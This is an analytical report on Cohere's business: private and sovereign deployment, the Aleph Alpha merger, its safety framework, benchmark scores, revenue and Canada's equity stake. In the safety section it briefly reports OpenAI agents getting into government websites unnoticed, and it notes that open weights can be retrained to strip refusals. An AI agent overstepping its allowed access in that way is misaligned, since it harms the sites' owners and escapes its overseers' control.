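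Gomez accepts that few countries can own everything an AI system depends on. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together hold 90 percent of the world's computing power. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, he told Nolan (2026) that other democracies should find partners for the parts they lack, and that they should "back champions and not spread our bets". That advice is in tension with his warnings about single points of failure, because if several governments rely on Cohere for updates and Cohere fails, they will all lose those updates at once.

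A customer can get the same protection from a switch-off by downloading another developer's open-weight model. Gomez answers that running one is expensive because somebody has to maintain the software around it as models change. That is a good reason to pay Cohere, but the customer is then depending on a supplier for the sake of convenience.

### The Aleph Alpha merger

Cohere is trying to become a domestic supplier in more than one country by merging with Aleph Alpha. The companies announced the deal in April 2026, two months after Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that Schwarz Group, the German retailer behind Lidl and a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in financing. The combined company would be worth about $20 billion, keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere would make up roughly 90%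 of it.

In mid-November, accounts still conflicted on whether the merger had closed, so a buyer who needs a German contracting party should check. German customers would gain local staff and a company their own government can regulate, but they would still depend on American chips, and a Canadian company would still control most of the research.

### Safety when the provider can't see

Cohere was one of 16 companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish how they would handle severe risks. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025), published in response, covers malicious uses, such as writing malware or producing child sexual abuse material, and harm from ordinary use, such as discriminatory decisions or insecure code. Cohere judges how likely and how severe each harm is in the settings where its business customers use the models. The frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic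 had in 2025 relied more on capability thresholds, which required the lab to apply stronger safeguards if, for example, a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.

Cohere's approach suits a bank, which is far more likely to reject loan applicants unfairly than to help anyone make a weapon. But judging a model's risks by its intended customer is little help in predicting what happens when somebody else gets the model, and it sets no clear point at which a more capable model would need different treatment.

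Private deployment makes it harder for Cohere to stop misuse or withdraw a faulty model. A lab that runs its own API can check requests for misuse, close an account, and withdraw a faulty model from every customer on the same day. Gomez told Nolan that Cohere can't remotely access disconnected installations or revoke service. This makes the installations sovereign, but it also means that Cohere can't detect a customer's employee using the model to write malware, or stop a customer from running a version that Cohere knows to be dangerous.

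Cohere's best reply is that it knows who these customers are. A bank has signed a contract, answers to a regulator, and can keep its own logs. It is also better placed than Cohere to notice that a mortgage adviser has no reason to ask about network intrusion. Agents on an air-gapped system also can't attack other companies' computers, because they have no outside connection. And central control doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching. Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the securities regulator without the company noticing at the time.

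The reply works reasonably well for a bank but less well for a government, because a defence ministry or police force may itself misuse the model, and the state that would have to investigate is also the customer. Contracts don't help much if Cohere never learns of the breach. Cohere could require customers to report incidents and let independent auditors read their logs, or it could issue licences that expire unless the customer installs safety updates. An expiring licence would let Cohere withdraw a faulty model, but it would also fail Gomez's continuity test.

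None of this applies to open-weight releases. Anyone can download Command A+ without signing a contract with Cohere, retrain it to remove its refusals, and keep it indefinitely. Cohere nevertheless signed a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, along with several large Silicon Valley companies, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. The signatories opposed restricting such models and asked for narrower rules against copying American ones. Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but had reservations about safeguards.

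The remaining defence is that Cohere's open models aren't capable enough to do much harm that other available models couldn't already do. That is plausible for Command A+, which failed three-quarters of the difficult command-line tasks in Cohere's own tests. It will be less plausible for the frontier models that Cohere is now raising money to build. If Cohere releases the weights of those models too, it won't be able to recall them.

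## Can Cohere compete with the largest labs, and does it need the best models?

Cohere's current models are a long way behind the best ones. The business could still do well, because many companies may not need the best model for the work they want done.

### How Command A+ compares

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. It published a new version of this index on 27 October 2026. The table shows scores from that day, except the Command A+ score, which comes from a later update.

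| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open since November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
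| Command A+ | Cohere | Open | 6 |

The leaders change quickly. By 19 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and neither model is in the table. Large open-weight models such as Command A+ have a median score of 23.

Getting the best scores is expensive. An average task in the index cost $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra, but $1.27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored three points less than Opus. Artificial Analysis lists a cost of zero for Command A+ because Cohere's API for it is free within limits, but that figure excludes what a bank pays for a licence and chips. Command A+ took 3.5 minutes per task, against a median of 13.5 for similar models, and wrote about half as many tokens, so a customer running it privately needs less computing.

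When Command A+ came out in May 2026, it scored 37 on an older version of the index, level with Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). The tests have become harder since then, so the drop from 37 to 6 doesn't mean the model got worse. But Anthropic's newer small model scores 36 on the harder tests, which puts Cohere 30 points behind five months after the two companies' models were level.

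In May, Command A+ also ranked first at not making things up. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered only about 9 percent of questions correctly, but it declined to answer 78 percent and got just 13 percent wrong. That suits retrieval-augmented generation, in which the worst mistake a model can make is to guess when the documents don't contain the answer.

Office work makes up a quarter of the index, but it contributed almost nothing to the model's score of 6 if Artificial Analysis adds up the scores without rescaling them. Avoiding false answers counts for 5 percent of the index and correct answers to factual questions for 10 percent, so the May results on those two measures would account for 0.05 × 86 + 0.10 × 9, or about 5 of the 6 points. One of the office tests has agents carry out tasks across business software, which is what Cohere sells North to do. Cohere could object that half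 of the index consists of coding and science, which a mortgage adviser doesn't need, but that wouldn't explain a low score on office work.

### Is adoption the bottleneck?

Gomez told Newcomer Pod in June 2026 that Cohere was "not trying to compete at the very frontier". He called a contest over who can spend the most money "a losing race". In his view, the bottleneck was adoption, because models were good enough for 90 percent of what a company wants to do and companies were still catching up with models that were one or two years old. He thought companies had hardly started using AI outside coding, and that their token use could grow another 10 or 100 times.

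Companies have been slow to adopt AI. Only 12 percent of Canadian businesses reported using it to produce goods or deliver services in 2025, according to official statistics that Cohere cites. BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric* mentions a study that found 95 percent of corporate generative AI trials fail. Neither figure shows why adoption has been slow. A trial can fail because nobody had time to reorganise the work around the new tool, which would support Gomez's argument, or because the model made too many mistakes, which wouldn't.

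Some evidence supports the second explanation. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, the best model Artificial Analysis measured met every requirement on only 33 percent of tasks. Test designers pick hard cases, so models must do better on ordinary paperwork. But banks and governments also have many difficult documents, which no model handles reliably yet.

Gomez's 90 percent is also an estimate of the share of work models can do, not of what that work is worth. Suppose a company has 90 easy tasks worth $1 each and 10 hard ones worth $10 each. The hard tasks are 10 percent of the tasks but more than half of the value. Gomez granted that the last 10 percent was "super valuable".

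The value of a better model depends on how much less often it fails and what each failure costs. FrontierCode, one of the coding tests in the index, measures how often the person in charge of a project would accept a model's change. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 46 percent of the time and the best open-weight model 28 percent, so the weaker model fails 18 more times in 100 tasks. If each failure wastes an hour of an engineer's time at $100, the better model is worth an extra $18 per task. If two models answer questions about holiday entitlement correctly 99 and 98 percent of the time, and each mistake costs $10 to fix, the better one is worth an extra 10 cents per question.

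This helps explain why coding agents became the first big business use of AI, and why they are a difficult market for Cohere. Gomez acknowledged that coding had taken off, but said it might be reaching saturation and that companies that had told staff to spend freely were now setting limits. He expected developers to compress their models, prices to fall and use to grow. Cohere has entered the market with *North Mini Code*, a small open model for developers who want to run a coding agent on modest hardware. It scores 3 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere*.

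### How long does a model keep its value?

The interviewer raised a different objection with Gomez, citing Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks. Ghodsi had described spending $10 million on a training run, using a cluster of chips that cost $20 million, and said the resulting model was worth nothing three months later. He argued that people who use AI models simply move to the next one, whereas old software loses its customers slowly.

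Gomez replied that this happened in 2024, when models weren't very good at anything and each new one was a large improvement. He said most business users no longer notice a big change every three months, although scientists working on the hardest problems do.

Cohere's record supports both men's views. Command A+ was level with Anthropic's small model but fell behind within months, much as Ghodsi would have predicted. Yet Cohere's recurring revenue more than doubled in the year to September 2026, even though its main model for about the first eight months was Command A, from March 2025. Private deployment probably helps Cohere keep customers between releases. A developer can change APIs in an afternoon, but a bank that has tested a model, connected it to its files and trained its staff has good reason to wait for Cohere's next model rather than switch. A bank choosing its first supplier,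 however, will compare the models available now.

### Free models and private offers from rivals

Open-weight models put more pressure on Cohere than the expensive leading models do, because a bank can run them on its own machines, as it can Cohere's. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts it about three months behind the best closed models. Cohere's older model Command A is also priced well above comparable models, at $2.50 per million input tokens (the median is $0.43) and $10 per million output tokens (the median is $0.85).

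Gomez backed up his reply about the cost of upkeep by comparing free models to open-source databases, which anyone can run but most companies pay someone else to run. The comparison is a good argument for Cohere's services and a weaker one for training its own models. Amazon makes money by running PostgreSQL, an open-source database it didn't write, and a consulting firm could do the same with Kimi.

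Asked why Cohere doesn't do that, Gomez said having its own models lets it offer customers more. He said ready-made models are often not good enough or too expensive to run, so customers want one adapted to their needs. Other companies can retrain an open-weight model, but Cohere has the original training data and methods, which allows deeper changes. It would be easier to judge how much this matters if Cohere published customers' before-and-after results and compared them with those of an open model adapted with the same data.

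Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* also warns that untrusted models can leak data even when customers host the models themselves. Model weights can't send data on their own, but an agent with web or email access can. The concern is legitimate, but it also benefits Cohere, because the strongest open models in the table are Chinese and many governments won't use them.

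Closed rivals have moved into private deployment too. Since 2025, Google has let customers run Gemini on their own premises, including on air-gapped machines. Mistral, a French developer, also sells private deployments, and Fortune (2026) names it alongside Cohere as one of the few prominent developers outside the United States and China. A Canadian bank worried about American export controls has a reason to prefer Cohere to Google, but that worry gives a French ministry no reason to choose Cohere over Mistral.

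In October, Cohere formed an alliance with PwC, beginning in Canada, which could bring it customers through the accounting firm's consultants. Selling to European governments could be harder. Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, points out that Europe's cloud act defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, and that nobody has tested the definition. Cohere will have a Berlin headquarters after its merger with Aleph Alpha, but its owners will be mostly outside the EU. If European governments apply the definition strictly, they may have to buy from other companies.

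Competing on price may also get harder for Cohere. Nichols reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all developing their own chips, which could reduce what they pay to run their models. Cohere will keep buying chips from other companies.

### What Cohere means by the frontier

Four months after Gomez called the spending race a losing one, Cohere's three founders published a post titled *Who gets to build the frontier for AI*. It accompanied a funding round meant to pay for frontier models, and one news headline quoted the phrase "frontier fatalism". The phrase presumably means accepting that only a few very rich labs can build the best models, which is close to what Gomez had seemed to accept in June.

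Cohere has always used the word "frontier" loosely. Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) calls the company "a frontier foundational model developer" whose models compete with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In the same month as the podcast, Gomez wrote in Fortune (2026) that the alliance between Canada and Germany gave nations access to "cutting-edge capability". If the frontier means the small group of companies that train large general models themselves, Cohere has belonged to it since its early years, and Gomez was only ruling out first place.

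So Cohere may have chosen the word's more ambitious sense in October rather than redefined it. But its spending plan did change, since as recently as December 2025 Gomez was presenting the lack of huge data-centre projects as an advantage.

Cohere's new round could raise up to $5 billion, which isn't enough to match the leaders. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Cohere's whole round would cover about six weeks of that loss. Cohere has also promised to spend more than C$4 billion on research and infrastructure in Canada between 2024 and 2031. That averages about C$500 million ($360 million) a year, which is in the range of what Gomez said the business cost in 2024.

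A more realistic goal would be a model that is among the best of its size, or the best at a few office tasks. Moonshot got within 12 points of the leader, so a company can come fairly close without being one of the three richest labs. Cohere describes Command A+ as the last of the Command A family, and its successor will show more about the company's aims than either the podcast or the post. A score near 30 would fit what Gomez said in June, while a score above 50 would mean that Cohere was competing with the largest labs.

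### Revenue, customers and valuation

Cohere reports its growth using annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts. A three-year contract adds a full year's fee to ARR as soon as the customer signs it, before they have paid anything, so ARR can be much higher than the revenue a company has booked.

Press reports put Cohere's annualised revenue at about $13 million at the end of 2023 and $35 million in early 2024. Reuters reported about $100 million in May 2025, and CNBC, citing a memo to investors, reported ARR of about $240 million at the end of that year. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) cites Cohere as saying that ARR grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September 2026, but gives no dollar figure. If ARR was between $100 million and $240 million a year earlier, it was roughly $265 million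 to $640 million in September 2026.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). That is roughly 80 to 190 times Cohere's revenue. Cohere is growing fast, but even if its revenue tripled again, it would still be only a few percent of OpenAI's.

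The customer count is hard to reconcile with these figures. If Cohere had only about 15 customers a year before it had 300, ARR of at least $100 million would mean that they paid an average of almost $7 million each. Cohere must be counting something narrower than all paying customers, perhaps buyers of North, which became generally available only in August 2025. Some of the 300 may also have come through acquisitions. Until Cohere defines "customer", ARR growth is the better measure.

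Cohere's latest funding round, its Series E, aims to raise up to C$7 billion (US$5 billion) at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (US$25.5 billion, at C$1.40 to the US dollar). Bloomberg reported a valuation of US$20.5 billion, which excludes the new money. Schwarz Group leads the round. Cohere wouldn't say how much investors had committed, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first part to close included "most of it".

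At a valuation of $20.5 billion, investors are paying between 32 and 77 times Cohere's ARR. That price makes sense only if they expect several more years of rapid growth, or if some of them, such as governments, value Cohere for other reasons.

### Canada's stake

The Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) in Cohere, which would buy about 4.5 percent of the company at the full valuation. According to *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026), this is probably the federal government's largest ever equity investment in a single private technology company, and it nearly equals the sum the government recently promised to all of Canadian venture capital.

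Supporters see the government's investment as a way to keep an AI developer in Canada. Prime Minister Mark Carney pointed to the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries. In return, Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and expects to add more than 1,500 jobs there by 2031, about 1,000 of them technical. The government also gets shares, so taxpayers will gain if Cohere succeeds, which they wouldn't with a grant. After the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, a supplier that Washington can't cut off access to has value apart from its benchmark scores.

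Policy experts have questioned both the size of the government's investment and whether governments should favor particular companies. Venture capitalists want to know which milestones Cohere must meet and how much control the government gets. Those terms matter because a 4.5 percent shareholder can't normally stop a company from moving its research abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer. Cohere's C$4 billion spending promise also includes spending since 2024, so part of it is money Cohere would have spent anyway.

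The government will also have conflicting interests. It can buy Cohere's products, it writes the rules for AI, and it now profits if Cohere's shares rise. A department may feel pressure to choose Cohere even if it finds a rival's model better or cheaper. Open tenders with published test results would reduce that risk and give Cohere useful evidence if it won.

The stake is easier to justify as insurance than as an investment. A country that wants a working alternative in an emergency can accept a weaker model if it has tested that model on the services it would need to keep running, but an investor who pays at least 32 times ARR needs Cohere to beat companies with better models and more money.

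### Will Cohere list its shares?

Gomez said in October 2025 that Cohere could go public "soon", but in November 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal that the timing was uncertain. Anthropic's listing that month showed that investors would buy shares in an AI developer. *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (Rieger, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at the end of its first day at nearly $1.3 trillion, while the Associated Press puts it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Even with the new money, Cohere is worth no more than 2 percent of that.

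Technology shares fell sharply the next day, and Cohere has just raised billions privately, so it has little need to sell shares in a weak market. Waiting to list gives its employees and early investors fewer chances to sell their shares and leaves outsiders with less information for judging the company. To list, Cohere would have to publish its audited revenue, its margins, and any heavy dependence on a few customers, including those that are also shareholders.
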